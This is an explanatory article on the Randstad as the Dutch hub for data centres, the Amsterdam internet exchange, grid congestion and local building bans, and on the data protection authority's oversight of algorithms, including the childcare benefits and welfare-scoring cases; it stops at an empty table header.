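# The Randstad as the Dutch centre for data centres, AI research and algorithm oversight

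## The Randstad and its internet exchange

The Randstad ("rim city") is a ring of cities in the western Netherlands. The four large ones are Amsterdam, Rotterdam, The Hague and Utrecht. Haarlem, Leiden, Delft and other towns lie between them, and a stretch of farmland called the Green Heart fills the middle. The Randstad has no official border, so any figure for its size depends on the boundary used.

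A generous definition of the Randstad includes all of the four provinces it touches, North Holland, South Holland, Utrecht and Flevoland. The first three had 8.3 million inhabitants at the end of 2025, according to *Bevolkingsontwikkeling; regio per maand*, a population table from the national statistics office, CBS. Flevoland adds a little under half a million, bringing the total to about 8.8 million of the country's 18.1 million people. The four provinces produced €603 billion in 2024, or 54% of Dutch GDP, according to provisional figures in CBS's *Regional key figures; National Accounts*.

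Those provinces also contain a good deal of countryside. CBS's *Randstad region* uses a tighter definition, which leaves out the north of North Holland, the area around Alkmaar and the south-east of Utrecht, and keeps only the city of Almere from Flevoland. On the 2024 figures, that smaller Randstad has about 7.7 million people (43% of the population) and an output of €554 billion (49%). Under either definition, the Randstad has about half of the Dutch economy, so we would expect it to have roughly half of any given Dutch industry. Only a clearly larger share is a sign that the region specialises in that industry.

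The Randstad's cities have different roles. Amsterdam, which had 941,927 inhabitants at the end of 2025 according to CBS's *Population dynamics; birth, death and migration per region*, has the internet exchange. Amsterdam and neighbouring Haarlemmermeer, the municipality around Schiphol airport, have the country's densest group of data centres, which are buildings full of servers with the power supply, cooling and network links they need. The Hague has the national government and its regulators, including the data protection authority that monitors algorithms. Rotterdam has the port and a university, Delft has a university of technology, and Leiden and Utrecht have large general universities. Utrecht also has SURFnet, the computer network of Dutch higher education, which helped found the exchange. Amsterdam has two universities, and much of the region's AI research happens in laboratories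 that these universities share with companies and public bodies.

The Randstad has no single government and matches none of the three tiers of the Dutch state (national, provincial and municipal). *Evolving regional spaces in the southern Randstad* (Spaans and Zonneveld, 2014) calls it the most famous Dutch "soft space", an area that planners work with although no elected body answers for it. In the southern half, they argue, the province is too large for the daily traffic between a city and its suburbs, and the municipality is too small. Officials therefore keep setting up cooperation bodies in between, and these tend not to last. Eight city regions with legal duties, four of them in the Randstad, ceased to exist in 2015. Rotterdam, The Hague and 21 smaller neighbours then formed a metropolitan authority, but its responsibilities are transport and economic development, according to the OECD's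 *The Metropolitan Region of Rotterdam-The Hague, Netherlands* (2016).

The OECD review *Randstad Holland, Netherlands* (2007) concluded that the four cities made poor use of their proximity and did not form an integrated urban system. That finding is nearly twenty years old, but there was never a Randstad-wide plan to host data centres, supervise algorithms and train AI researchers. Each city developed its role separately, and Amsterdam's began with a cable between research institutes.

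### How the exchange grew

An internet exchange is a shared facility where separate networks exchange traffic directly. Amsterdam got one because its scientists were online early. CWI, the national research institute for mathematics and computer science, had an open internet connection in 1988, before other institutions in Europe. According to BI Platform's *CWI viert 30 jaar open internet in Europa* (2018), CWI became a junction for traffic between Europe and the United States. Companies gained access later, and private individuals in 1993.

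By the end of that year a single local network ran through the computer rooms of CWI, the physics institute NIKHEF and the academic computing centre SARA, which were neighbours on what is now Amsterdam Science Park, in the Watergraafsmeer district. This network was the forerunner of the Amsterdam Internet Exchange, or AMS-IX, which formally began in February 1994. An early notice from SURFnet, Nederkoorn's *The Amsterdam Internet Exchange*, lists the first five networks as Ebone, EuropaNET, EUnet, NLnet and SURFnet. To connect, an internet provider needed only an agreement to swap traffic with any one of the networks already there. Enough providers wanted to join that the exchange was already adding faster switching equipment at SARA.

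The exchange had 100 members six years after its founding, growth that AMS-IX (2024) attributes to the many start-ups on the Science Park. It is a neutral non-profit, and by January 2024 some 80% of its customers came from abroad. AMS-IX's *2025 Facts & Figures* (2026) gives the latest full count, 902 connected networks in Amsterdam. The latest traffic record announced by AMS-IX (2026) is 15 terabits (trillion bits) per second, reached at about nine in the evening on 15 April 2026. The exchange carried 35.66 exabytes in 2025, four times as much as in 2015 and an average of about 9 terabits per second.

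The number of networks at the exchange looks roughly stable, though the counts need a little care. The Internet Society's *Amsterdam Internet Exchange* page lists 843 members in May 2026, with 59 arrivals and 64 departures over the previous twelve months. It uses PeeringDB, a public directory that networks fill in themselves. The exchange's own total for 2025 includes small networks that joined under a new scheme offering free connections. The growth is in the size of the connections. The number of 400-gigabit ports, the largest kind that AMS-IX reports, rose by 65% in a year, while traffic rose by 4%.

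Frankfurt has a larger internet exchange than Amsterdam. Its traffic reached 22.30 terabits per second on 10 November 2026, according to Telecompaper's *DE-CIX sees record internet traffic with GTA VI pre-downloads* (2026). Downloads of the video game contributed heavily to that evening's peak, but Frankfurt's previous record, set in January, was already about 18.7 terabits per second.

### Why data centres gather around it

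Suppose five networks want to swap traffic. Without an exchange, they need ten cables, one for each pair, or they must pay a third company to carry the traffic between them. With an exchange, each network runs one line to a shared switch. A sixth network that joins with one line gets five possible partners, and each of the five gains a possible partner without doing anything. The hundredth network gets ninety-nine. The number of pairs among *n* networks is *n*(*n* − 1)/2, which is 10 for five networks, 4,950 for a hundred and more than 400,000 for 902. The value of the exchange rises less steeply than this formula because many pairs have hardly any traffic to swap, but it does rise, which gives networks a reason to connect where others already are.

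To use the exchange, a network operator has to put its own equipment within reach of the switch. Most operators don't want to own a building for this, so they rent space in a colocation data centre, whose owner lets space and power to many customers. Once dozens of networks have equipment in one building, it also attracts companies such as banks and streaming services. These companies may care little about the exchange itself, but from there they can reach all those networks over a short cable.

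When the first buildings fill up, operators build new ones nearby and connect them to the old ones. The data centre company Equinix did this at Science Park, where it connected its AM3 building to the older sites at Nikhef and Vancis (a successor to SARA's computer rooms). This gave its tenants direct access to more than 250 international networks, according to Digitalisation World's *Equinix, Vancis and Nikhef boost network connectivity*. By 2024 AMS-IX had equipment in 16 data centres in and around Amsterdam and in South Holland, so a company can connect to the exchange from a site far from the original computer rooms.

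In 2021, the law firm Stibbe's *Increasing control of data centre locations* described three densely connected clusters, the only ones of their kind in the Netherlands: Science Park, Amsterdam Southeast and Schiphol-Rijk, which is in Haarlemmermeer. Besides the exchange, Stibbe credits the country's position in Europe and its many sea cables. It is hard to say how much of the clustering the exchange would have produced without them, since cables attract networks, which are a reason to land more cables.

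Hyperscale data centres are very large and usually serve one company. Dutch national rules define them by site area and power demand. A company that fills a whole building benefits less from having other companies nearby. It needs cheap land, room to expand and a great deal of electricity, and it can accept a somewhat longer route to the exchange. In 2021 the country had hyperscale data centres in two places, Eemshaven on the northern coast and Middenmeer in the far north of North Holland. Middenmeer is in a Randstad province but outside the Randstad as CBS defines it, so under that narrower definition the Randstad had no hyperscale data centres.

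AI work divides in a similar way, into training and inference. Training a model takes thousands of chips running for weeks or months. Nearly all the traffic runs between chips in the same building, nobody is waiting for a reply, and the operator can slow the work down for a few hours if necessary. Training can therefore be done wherever there is power. Inference means answering users, and every question and answer has to cross the public internet. A data centre beside an exchange can send the answer directly to the user's own internet provider, with few detours.

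Light covers about 200 kilometres of glass fibre in a millisecond, so placing a model in Eemshaven instead of Amsterdam adds only two or three milliseconds to a round trip. A person waiting a second or more for a chatbot's reply will not notice the difference. The delay matters more for live speech, online games and services that make dozens of calls to each other for every request. For inference in general, Amsterdam is attractive more for the number of networks within direct reach than for the shorter distance.

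### Power and its units

Engineers measure the power a data centre uses in megawatts (MW) and the capacity of its grid connection in megavolt-amperes (MVA). The capacity has to be slightly larger than the power used because some of the alternating current in the cable does no useful work.

A colocation data centre whose servers draw 8 MW uses 9.6 MW in total if cooling and other equipment add a fifth. If 96% of the apparent power does useful work, the owner must request a connection of 9.6 ÷ 0.96 = 10 MVA. If the local substation can handle 100 MVA and existing customers have contracts for 95, the new data centre has to wait until the grid operator builds more capacity. This is called grid congestion, and it can occur even if the existing customers draw only 60 MVA on an ordinary day, because they are entitled to the full 95.

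The law firm Slaughter and May calls grid congestion the biggest obstacle to building data centres in the Netherlands. In 2025, about 14,000 applications for a total of some 9 gigawatts were waiting at the regional grid companies. At TenneT, which runs the high-voltage grid, just over 200 requests totalled 38 gigawatts. These requests come from all kinds of large customers, not only data centres, and some of the projects will surely never go ahead. In the most congested areas, though, a connection can take up to ten years.

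A data centre can sometimes get a grid connection sooner by accepting less certain supply. One type of contract guarantees power about 85% of the time, and another only in fixed blocks such as the night. These contracts suit a company that owns its whole building and can move AI training to quiet hours, but are a poor fit for a colocation owner, whose many tenants each have a contract that promises power around the clock. This is particularly awkward for Amsterdam, because 55 of the 57 large data centres that Stibbe counted in North Holland in 2021 were colocation.

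### Who decides where a data centre goes

Municipalities control land use, but their power over data centres was limited. As Stibbe explains, Dutch planning rules treated a data centre as a light burden on its surroundings, so an ordinary business park would normally allow one. If the area's plan permitted it and the design met the building rules, the municipality could not refuse a permit. To steer data centres, it had to write specific rules for them, as towns do for supermarkets within a shopping district. Where it owned the land, it could also set conditions in the lease. Amsterdam and Haarlemmermeer had no specific rules in 2019, so they began with a temporary freeze. A new planning act has since replaced the old zoning plans, but municipalities still draw up the local plan.

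The province can overrule a municipality on where data centres are built. North Holland's draft strategy of 2021 named business sites in four municipalities (Amsterdam, Haarlemmermeer, Diemen and Hollands Kroon, which includes Middenmeer) and proposed to ban large data centres everywhere else in the province. The state sets the broad direction through its national spatial strategy, in which it allowed colocation around Amsterdam if it depended on the dense connections there, named Almere and South Holland as the next areas to explore, and preferred to have hyperscale data centres at the edges of the country.

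The grid operator, rather than any of these governments, allocates electricity. TenneT handles projects of around 100 MW and more, and a regional company, Liander in Amsterdam, handles smaller ones. The operator must offer a connection within a reasonable time, but it may refuse while there is no capacity, provided that it works on expanding the grid. In congested areas it must follow an order of priority set by the national regulator, the Authority for Consumers and Markets. Priority goes to customers who relieve the congestion, to safety services and to essential public services. Data centres have no priority of their own, though one that works exclusively for a priority customer can apply jointly with it.

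A developer therefore needs both a plot that three levels of government will accept and a place near the front of the grid operator's queue, and having one does little to speed up the other. A company with a building permit in Amsterdam may wait years for its grid connection. It could build in the north instead, where Slaughter and May still see some room on the grid, but it would have to give up direct access to most of those 900 networks or pay for a long line back to them.

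## The 2019 pause on new data centres and what followed

In July 2019 Amsterdam and Haarlemmermeer halted new data centres for a year. *The impact of the temporary halt of new data centers* (2019), a statement by the Dutch Data Center Association, the industry's trade body, gives the date as 12 July, while Haarlemmermeer's papers give 11 July. Both municipalities used a preparatory decision (*voorbereidingsbesluit*), a planning instrument that freezes certain developments while officials write new rules.

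The municipalities needed a freeze because they could not refuse a permit without specific rules for data centres. According to its later data centre policy (Gemeente Haarlemmermeer, 2020), Haarlemmermeer had too little control over where data centres were built. Writing specific rules takes longer than filing an application, so a company that heard of coming restrictions could apply first and be judged under the old plan. Under a preparatory decision, the municipality puts new applications on hold and judges them once the new plan is ready.

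The freeze covered all new data centres, not only hyperscale ones. A freeze on hyperscale alone would have stopped very little, because the country's two hyperscale sites were elsewhere and nearly all the growth around Amsterdam was in colocation. Projects already under way or waiting for a permit could go ahead, and neighbouring towns such as Almere, Aalsmeer and Diemen stayed open to new data centres.

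Haarlemmermeer's data centres were using about 18% of the municipality's electricity. Consultants expected data centres in the Amsterdam metropolitan area to need 2,500 MVA of power by 2030, and 250 hectares of land if companies kept to low buildings. Two research firms, BCI and CE Delft, counted only 2,400 data centre jobs in the whole metropolitan area and found little sign that data centres attract other technology companies. Another firm, Stratix, counted 5,000 to 7,000 jobs in Haarlemmermeer alone, but included the wider industry, such as builders, security firms and suppliers.

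Haarlemmermeer nevertheless wanted to keep the colocation companies. It believed that the dense connections they needed would not exist anywhere else in the country for at least seven to ten years, and that companies it turned away would move abroad.

### The ceilings of 2020

Both municipalities replaced the freeze with limited growth. In December 2020, Amsterdam's council chose the lowest of the options before it, an average of 67 MVA a year and 670 MVA in total by 2030, according to the city's current policy (Gemeente Amsterdam, 2026). New data centres could go only to Science Park, the port, the Schinkelkwartier in the south and Amstel III, a business park in Amsterdam Southeast.

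*The future of data centers in the Amsterdam Metropolitan Area* (Dutch Data Center Association, 2020) cites a ceiling for Haarlemmermeer of 750 MVA by 2030, spread over four business parks, including Schiphol-Rijk. That figure comes from the municipality's draft policy. The adopted document also mentions 660 MVA, but as a forecast of demand. Amsterdam, with 670 MVA, and Haarlemmermeer, with 750 MVA, were together prepared to take more than half of the growth consultants expected across the metropolitan area.

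New data centres could draw at most 1.2 times the power that reached their servers, a ratio called power usage effectiveness. Cooling and other equipment could therefore add no more than a fifth to what the servers used. Amsterdam also required owners to supply residual heat for homes. In Haarlemmermeer, any data centre that wanted more than 80 MVA had to have its own high-voltage station, because a public one takes up four to seven hectares and is hard to place near houses.

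The trade association was pleased with the result, which it described as another ten years of growth. Computable (2020), a Dutch technology magazine, wrote that Amsterdam did not dare to impose a complete stop. Parts of the policy lacked legal force at first. Haarlemmermeer's council changed its zoning rules in October 2020, but expected to need at least three more years to add the permitted areas and their power limits.

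### From a ceiling to a ban

The province and the state both added limits in February 2022. North Holland confined new data centres to business parks in Amsterdam, Haarlemmermeer and Hollands Kroon. The draft had also included Diemen. Elsewhere in the province, it prohibits data centres with more than 2,000 square metres of space and more than 5 MVA of power.

The national government froze new hyperscale data centres, which it defined as sites of more than 10 hectares with at least 70 MW, except at one location in Groningen and one in Hollands Kroon. A permanent rule replaced the freeze on 1 January 2024. The rule has little effect in a dense city, since a tower on a small plot stays below the area threshold however much power it uses.

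By then Amsterdam had decided that its own limit on power for data centres was too high. The high-voltage grid was full, as were parts of the local grid. In November 2023 the council passed a second preparatory decision, which also stopped existing data centres from expanding. The notice (Gemeente Amsterdam, 2023) allowed existing initiatives up to 350 MVA, about half of what the 2020 policy had allowed. On 28 December the city published a draft plan to refuse new applications by default, with exceptions, under a "no, unless" rule.

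That date became the deadline for applications under the old rules. In April 2025, alderman Zita Pels told the council that the city would accept only projects submitted before the deadline or already in late negotiations, according to NL Times' *Amsterdam not allowing any more data centers in the municipality* (2025). Four applications qualified. The council adopted the plan in June 2025, and the city will look at the question again in 2030.

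The ban applies to new data centres and expansions with more than 2,000 square metres of floor space and more than 5 MVA. The city judges smaller projects case by case and can depart from the ban in exceptional circumstances.

### Equinix in Amsterdam Southeast

Projects submitted before the deadline stay under the old rules until they are finished, which takes many years for large data centres. Equinix applied in time for a campus of four 60-metre towers in Amstel III, where the city also wants to build thousands of homes.

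NL Times' *Construction permit granted for massive data center in Amsterdam Zuidoost* (2026) reports that the finished campus would use 779 million kilowatt-hours a year. That is an average of about 89 MW, and 0.7% of the about 113 billion kilowatt-hours the Netherlands used in 2025. All the households in Amsterdam used 869 million kilowatt-hours in 2024.

The same report gives the campus an 80 MW connection, which could supply at most 701 million kilowatt-hours a year at full load, so the two figures can't describe the same thing. Perhaps the 80 MW is for the servers alone, or the 779 million is an upper limit for the permit. Actual use could be much lower, because customers take years to fill a data centre and seldom use all the power they reserve.

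Cooling the campus would take 1,095 million litres of drinking water a year, or 3 million litres a day. That is the domestic use of about 24,000 people, at roughly 125 litres per person a day.

Equinix will start with one tower because the grid has no room for the rest. That tower needs 274 million litres. The company is building its own link to TenneT's high-voltage grid, but TenneT must first build new substations around the city, which it expects to finish in 2036. Until then, the tower will use local grid capacity that Equinix requested years ago. Equinix's director, Michiel Eielts, calls this a compromise because the company is taking only half the capacity that Liander, the local grid operator, could give it. Equinix is also offering the new neighbourhood its residual heat for free.

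The official notice, Omgevingsdienst Noordzeekanaalgebied's *Ontwerpbesluit ter inzage gelegd* (2026), announced a single draft decision to grant Equinix an environmental permit for the data centre and permission to build the first tower. The press reported in July 2026 that Equinix had received its building permit, but the agency was inviting objections to the draft until 17 August. It had separately decided that the project did not need an environmental impact report.

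By then, more than 500 people had joined a campaign against the project (Darroch, 2026, *Campaigners call for Amsterdam to pull plug on giant data centre*). The city replied that withdrawing permission at that stage would expose it to legal action and penalties.

Owners of existing data centres can also have rights that predate the ban. Global Switch, which runs a large site in the west of the city, objected to the ban because it already had the right to 65,900 square metres and 72 MVA. In 2025 the regional environment agency granted it a permit for more data halls and a substation (Omgevingsdienst Noordzeekanaalgebied, 2025).

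### Microsoft in the port and Switch in Uithoorn

In Westpoort, the western port area, a developer is building a data centre, all of which Microsoft leased before construction began. Activists occupied the site in June 2026 and again on 6 November, when they used ladders to climb the fences despite the mayor's ban on the protest. Reports of their number range from dozens to several hundred. Riot police cleared the site and arrested dozens of people for trespassing, according to Hart van Nederland's *ME grijpt in bij bezetting bouwplaats datacentrum Microsoft* (2026).

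The protesters had several grievances. Gore-Langton (2026) reported in *Activists occupy site of Microsoft data centre in Amsterdam* that the climate and justice group Geef Tegengas organised the action and Extinction Rebellion joined it. Others came because Microsoft has sold cloud services to the Israeli military, and a banner on the crane carried a message against AI.

The lease also shows a weakness in how Dutch governments classify data centres. They have treated colocation centres as needing to be near Amsterdam and hyperscale centres as able to go elsewhere, but this distinction means little if one very large company rents a whole colocation building. Amsterdam's policy acknowledges that the two markets increasingly overlap, because companies with their own hyperscale sites rent space when they run short of capacity.

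Switch Datacenters plans to convert a warehouse into a data centre with a 60 MVA grid connection in Uithoorn, a town south of Amsterdam where the provincial ban applies. In July 2026 it signed an agreement with the municipality, Liander and several dozen greenhouse growers to build a network that would heat the greenhouses with heat from the servers. Liander supports the plan because the growers would otherwise need electric heat pumps, which would require larger grid connections.

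The provincial strategy for 2025–2027 allows such exceptions if a project relieves grid congestion, fits the municipality's aims and benefits the wider community. Switch still needs its permits, and van der Beek (2026) reports in *Switch Datacenters omzeilt bouwstop via vergroeningsplan* that the first phase could open in 2028 at the earliest.

Nearby Aalsmeer may also get a data centre. On 2 December 2026 the province exempted a plan for about 10,000 square metres there from its ban, according to Provincie Noord-Holland's *Provincie verleent ontheffing voor datacenter in Aalsmeer* (2026). The municipality must still decide on the building permit. The province gave weight to less lorry traffic and a greener site. These are rather ordinary advantages, and if they are enough for an exemption, the ban outside the three designated municipalities is weaker than it looks.

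### The industry's case and the city's

The trade association complained in 2019 that the freeze came without warning and contradicted the national government's wish to lead Europe in digital technology. The industry and the state were already planning to steer growth towards places within 30 kilometres of Amsterdam, and the association thought the freeze would disrupt those plans. It also said that companies had offered their residual heat for years and were usually waiting for the government to act.

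A better argument for data centres is that they replace less efficient server rooms. According to Amsterdam's own policy document, the national government closed 64 computer centres and moved the machines into four data centres, which reduced their electricity use from 235 to 128 gigawatt-hours (GWh, millions of kilowatt-hours) a year. Keeping such a data centre out of Amsterdam reduces the city's electricity use but may increase the country's. The argument is much weaker for new demand, such as additional AI computing, because it does not replace existing server rooms.

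The industry also warns of lost investment, and NL Times reported in October 2025 that Amsterdam's halt could cost the Dutch economy billions. The loss depends on what would have happened without the ban, since a project that has to wait until 2036 for electricity would bring in little money before then even if the city approved it.

Amsterdam's case for limiting data centres is based on their demand for land and grid capacity. A June 2024 study for the city found that slower data centre growth could make three new substations unnecessary. The substations themselves would occupy only about 21,000 square metres, but they would also need safety zones and underground space for cables. The city wants to keep this space for housing and other uses.

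Electricity is the more pressing shortage. The city has warned that the full grid threatens homes, dozens of schools and asylum shelters. In 2026 it found that the grid around Amstel III could not supply the 5,500 to 8,000 homes planned there. Equinix will use Liander's capacity for its first tower in the same area. The city's argument for the ban is therefore strong in Amstel III, but the ban came too late to apply there.

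### Whether the limits slowed growth

Data centres used 5.0% of Dutch electricity in 2025, up from 2.4% in 2019, the year of the pause, according to CBS's *Datacenters verbruiken 5,0 procent van de elektriciteit* (2026). They used 5,664 GWh in total, about twice as much as in 2019. In the European Union, only Ireland has a higher share.

Floor space developed quite differently. The table below combines CBS's electricity figures with the trade association's count of data floor (the area available for servers), as reprinted in Amsterdam's policy. Both sets of figures are national, but about 71% of the floor space is in the Amsterdam metropolitan area.

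| Year | Data floor (m²) | Electricity (GWh) |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 267,000 | 2,367 |
| 2019 | 328,000 | 2,747 |
| 2020 | 353,000 | 3,183 |
| 2021 | 369,000 | 3,730 |
| 2022 | 377,000 | 4,306 |

Growth in floor space fell from 23% in 2019 to 2% in 2022, while electricity use kept rising by 15 to 17% a year. Growth in electricity use then slowed to an average of about 10% a year between 2022 and 2025. CBS found that the number of large data centres had hardly changed in recent years, so most of the increase came from existing sites. Operators build halls first and fill them over several years, which a limit on new buildings does not prevent.

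The freeze may have contributed to the slowdown in construction, but the timing doesn't prove it. Buildings with permits from before July 2019 were still opening in the following years, and the electricity grid was filling up at the same time. A shortage of grid capacity can stop growth without any planning rule. In 2026 such a shortage led to a six-month halt on new connections in Utrecht.

Hollands Kroon seems an obvious but weak example of the limits pushing data centres elsewhere. Microsoft was in Middenmeer before the freeze, and a hyperscale site of that kind would probably not have gone to Amsterdam anyway. Its older site there used 1.17 billion kilowatt-hours in 2025, a fifth of all data centre consumption in the country, according to NL Times' *Microsoft data center uses 1% of all Dutch electricity* (2026).

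Equinix's project in Lelystad, Flevoland, is better evidence against Haarlemmermeer's prediction, made about five years earlier, that colocation companies wanting to be near Amsterdam would go abroad. Equinix, a colocation company, has begun work on the first of three buildings there, which would need 150 MW in total, according to Omroep Flevoland's *Advies*. The site is some 40 kilometres from Amsterdam. Equinix says in its application, *Realisatie datacenter Flevokusthaven* (2025), that it chose Flevoland for its available space and its closeness to Amsterdam's digital ecosystem. One project can't refute the prediction, and Equinix might have built in Lelystad even without a ban.

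Noord-Holland had 67 data centres in 2025 and forecasts 83 by 2030 and 92 by 2035, mostly in Hollands Kroon, Haarlemmermeer and Amsterdam, according to NL Times' *Noord-Holland forecasts surge in data centers to 92 sites* (2026). The forecast is based on current permit applications, and some of those projects may fail. Still, it suggests that the limits have not ended growth around Amsterdam.

A higher estimate of the power involved comes from Leitmotiv, a think tank that campaigns for a digital economy within environmental limits. Van Veen and von Witzleben (2026), in *How many more data centers can one Dutch province handle?*, found 26 planned projects in North Holland with a combined demand of 1.9 gigawatts. They assumed the data centres would use 22% of their capacity at first and 45% in the fifth year. Annual consumption would then rise from 3.8 billion kilowatt-hours to 7.7 billion,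 which is more than all Dutch data centres used in 2025.

Leitmotiv calls its estimate conservative, but it had to infer the power of some projects from their floor space, and it assumed that all 26 would open. Better data are hard to get. The province refused to give journalists its list of planned projects, and the official register of energy use lists only 104 data centres, while the trade association counts 186, according to Gore-Langton (2026), in *Most major Dutch data centres keep energy usage secret*. Around Amsterdam, 2036, when TenneT expects its new substations to be ready, will probably matter more than 2030, when the city reviews its ban.

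## The algorithm supervisor in The Hague

In January 2023 the Dutch data protection authority, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens (AP), opened a department to oversee algorithms, the Directie Coördinatie Algoritmes. The government had promised such a supervisor in its coalition agreement of December 2021, after a scandal over childcare benefits and a court ruling against a fraud-detection system called SyRI.

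### Childcare benefits and SyRI

Working parents in the Netherlands can claim a childcare allowance, which the tax authority pays in advance and checks afterwards. From 2013 the authority used a model to score applications for risk, and officials examined the highest-scoring ones by hand. Amnesty International reported in *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) that one input was whether the applicant had Dutch nationality. An application from a foreigner got a higher score than an otherwise identical one from a Dutch national.

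The harm to families came from what officials did after a high score, not from the score itself. Officials often stopped payments during an investigation, and they could reclaim a whole year's allowance over a small error such as a missing signature. Some families had to repay tens of thousands of euros. Officials also pursued whole childminding agencies on their own initiative, so the model explains only part of the affair. Tens of thousands of parents suffered, and the cabinet resigned in January 2021.

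The AP concluded in July 2020 that the tax authority had used nationality data unlawfully and in a discriminatory way. It fined the authority €2.75 million in December 2021 and another €3.7 million in April 2022, years after the practices began. The second fine was for a secret blacklist of suspected fraudsters.

SyRI, short for System Risk Indication, combined records on work, benefits, taxes, housing and debts to pick out people who might be committing fraud. The government used it on whole neighbourhoods, mostly poor ones. Civil rights groups and a trade union sued, and on 5 February 2020 the District Court of The Hague ruled that the law behind SyRI violated the right to private life. The court accepted that the state may link data to fight fraud, but objected that the government kept the risk model secret, so neither the people it scored nor the judges could check how it worked. The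 state did not appeal.

### What the department can and cannot do

The department's tasks are to identify risks that cut across sectors, help the many existing supervisors work together, and develop shared guidance on what the law requires of algorithms. Its budget was €1 million in 2023, due to grow to €3.6 million by 2026. At a rough €100,000 per employee, that would pay for about ten people in 2023 and 36 in 2026.

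These tasks do not include punishing anyone. The AP's power to do that comes from the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law, and other departments of the AP use it. The AP can demand documents, order an organisation to stop processing data and impose fines of up to €20 million or 4% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. It can use these powers against an algorithm only if the algorithm processes personal data, and only for breaches of privacy law, so it may be unable to act when an algorithm is merely inaccurate or badly managed.

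An experiment before the 2025 parliamentary election shows how the department works. In its *Rapportage AI & Algoritmes Nederland* (2026), the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens (AP) describes building voter profiles from the statements in two well-known voting guides, each matching a party's positions. It then asked four chatbots to name the top three parties for each profile. The chatbots directed most left-wing profiles to GroenLinks-PvdA and most right-wing ones to the PVV, and hardly ever recommended a centrist party. The AP published this evidence, which nobody else had, and warned voters not to rely on such advice. It also called on the providers to prevent it, but had to leave the remedy to them.

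The AP's authority also depends on where a company is based. In 2025 the digital rights group Bits of Freedom wanted Meta to offer Instagram and Facebook users a lasting choice of a timeline without profiling. The AP supervises the transparency of recommendation algorithms in the Netherlands, but it had no authority here because Meta's European seat is in Ireland and the European Commission supervises the largest platforms. Bits of Freedom instead sued Meta in a Dutch court and won. The court set a penalty of up to €5 million if Meta failed to comply.

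### The barometer turns red

The department publishes a report on AI and algorithms in the Netherlands twice a year. The sixth edition, dated February 2026, came out on 16 March. ICTRecht's *One AI Act, Multiple Supervisory Authorities* reports that the AP's "AI Impact Barometer", which shows its overall judgement as a colour, turned red that month.

The report also rates nine aspects of how well the country controls AI, on a four-step scale from "on course" to "insufficient progress". Four had the lowest rating. The registration of algorithms and the visibility of incidents already had it in summer 2025, and technical standards and the legal framework for supervision were also given it that winter. Three others needed "heightened attention". The two on course were public trust and knowledge, and the national AI ecosystem, which had improved thanks to investment and plans for a Dutch "AI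 factory".

These ratings are expert judgements, not counts of incidents or people harmed. The AP has an interest in some of them, since the slow arrival of its own powers helped to lower the score. The individual complaints are fairly easy to check, though. Companies need about ten European standards to comply with the new AI rules, but only one was ready for consultation in autumn 2026. Public bodies have little or no obligation to register their algorithms, so the national register lists only some of them. Organisations also often label AI systems as ordinary algorithms, according to MLex's *Speed up AI Act implementation, Dutch data watchdog urges government* (2026). This matters because the AI rules apply only to AI systems.

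The AP asked the new cabinet to invest in the register and in the government's guidelines for algorithms, to fund the supervisors, and to keep paying attention to how the state uses AI. It wanted registration to become compulsory for public bodies soon, and urged the government to hurry with the EU's AI Act.

The theme of the February edition was recruitment. Employers use AI to write job advertisements, conduct video interviews with virtual recruiters and screen applicants with online games. The AP found that for some of these games, an outsider cannot tell why a good score should predict good work. In one comparative test, the employer saw more detailed results than the candidate, which makes a rejection very hard to contest.

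Under the AI Act, recruitment is a high-risk use. A provider will have to show that its system helps to find the most suitable candidate, does not discriminate, and can explain its result to the applicant. The AP added that checking each tool separately is not enough. Suppose women pass each of three rounds at 90% of the rate for men. The gap in each round is modest, but women pass all three at only 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9, or about 73%, of the men's rate.

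In October 2026 the AP questioned a sample of debt collection agencies and found that they use AI to estimate the chance of recovering a debt and to search registers and the internet for a debtor's contact details, bank details or social media activity. Nieuws.nl's *AP ziet mogelijke risico's bij inzet van AI door incassobureaus* (2026) reports that the AP saw risks of wrong decisions and discrimination, and wanted an accountable employee involved in every important decision. The AP announced no penalties with this warning.

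### Rotterdam's welfare model and Amsterdam's

Rotterdam pays welfare benefits to about 30,000 people and cannot investigate them all every year. From 2017 to 2021 it used a model to help choose whom to check. The consultancy Accenture developed the first version. The model combined 500 decision trees and used 315 inputs about each person, including age, sex, neighbourhood, relationships, command of Dutch and caseworkers' impressions of the person's motivation or appearance. For some written remarks, the input recorded only whether a remark existed, so praise and criticism had the same effect. The model gave each person a score between 0 and 1, and those ranked near the top could expect an investigation into their bank statements and private lives.

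Rotterdam trained the model on 12,707 earlier investigations. Such data can mislead even if every record is correct. Suppose one in ten people in each of two groups breaks the rules. Inspectors check 1,000 people from the first group at random and find 100 violations. They check 1,000 from the second group only after tips from neighbours, and find 300. A model trained on these results will rate the second group as three times as risky. Rotterdam's records also did not separate deliberate fraud from honest mistakes, so a person who struggled with Dutch forms could resemble a fraudster.

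The Rekenkamer Rotterdam, the city's audit office, warned in April 2021 that the model could produce biased results, partly because language skills can stand in for a migration background. The municipality stopped using it later that year. In March 2023, the newsroom Lighthouse Reports and the magazine *WIRED* published *Inside the Suspicion Machine*. They had obtained the model and its training data, which allowed them to test it. The model gave women, young people, parents and people with poor Dutch higher scores than otherwise similar people.

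Amsterdam tried to do better with Smart Check, a model that assessed new applications for welfare. Its 15 inputs did not include sex or nationality. When an early version still wrongly flagged too many migrants, the developers changed the weights of the training data, and the difference largely disappeared. The city then tried the model on about 1,600 real applications in 2023. According to an investigation by *MIT Technology Review*, Lighthouse Reports and the newspaper *Trouw* (2025), it now wrongly flagged too many Dutch nationals and women, and it was no better than caseworkers at finding applications that deserved a closer look. Amsterdam ended the project that November, after spending about €500,000 on it.

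Rotterdam used its model on real people for years before anyone outside the project examined it properly. Amsterdam did roughly what a city should by testing first, listening to critics and stopping when the results were poor. Yet its failure is more discouraging than Rotterdam's for anyone who hopes to build a fair model, because the developers tried hard to remove bias and introduced a different bias.

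The AP seems to have had little to do with either outcome. Its algorithm department was set up only after Rotterdam had stopped, although the AP could have investigated under the GDPR from 2018. The department was in its first year during the Amsterdam case, and the city itself decided to stop. Auditors, journalists and city officials did the detailed work. With the compulsory register the AP wants, such people would at least know where to look.

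### Who will enforce the AI Act

On 20 April 2026 the government published a draft Implementation Act (*Uitvoeringswet AI-verordening*), which names the Dutch supervisors for the AI Act and gives them powers. Loyens & Loeff, a law firm, counts eight market surveillance authorities, the bodies that check whether AI systems meet the rules. *Legislative proposal* (De Wijs, 2026) counts ten. The two extra are senior legal officials who would supervise AI in the courts.

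| Authority | Head office | Proposed task |
|---|---|---|
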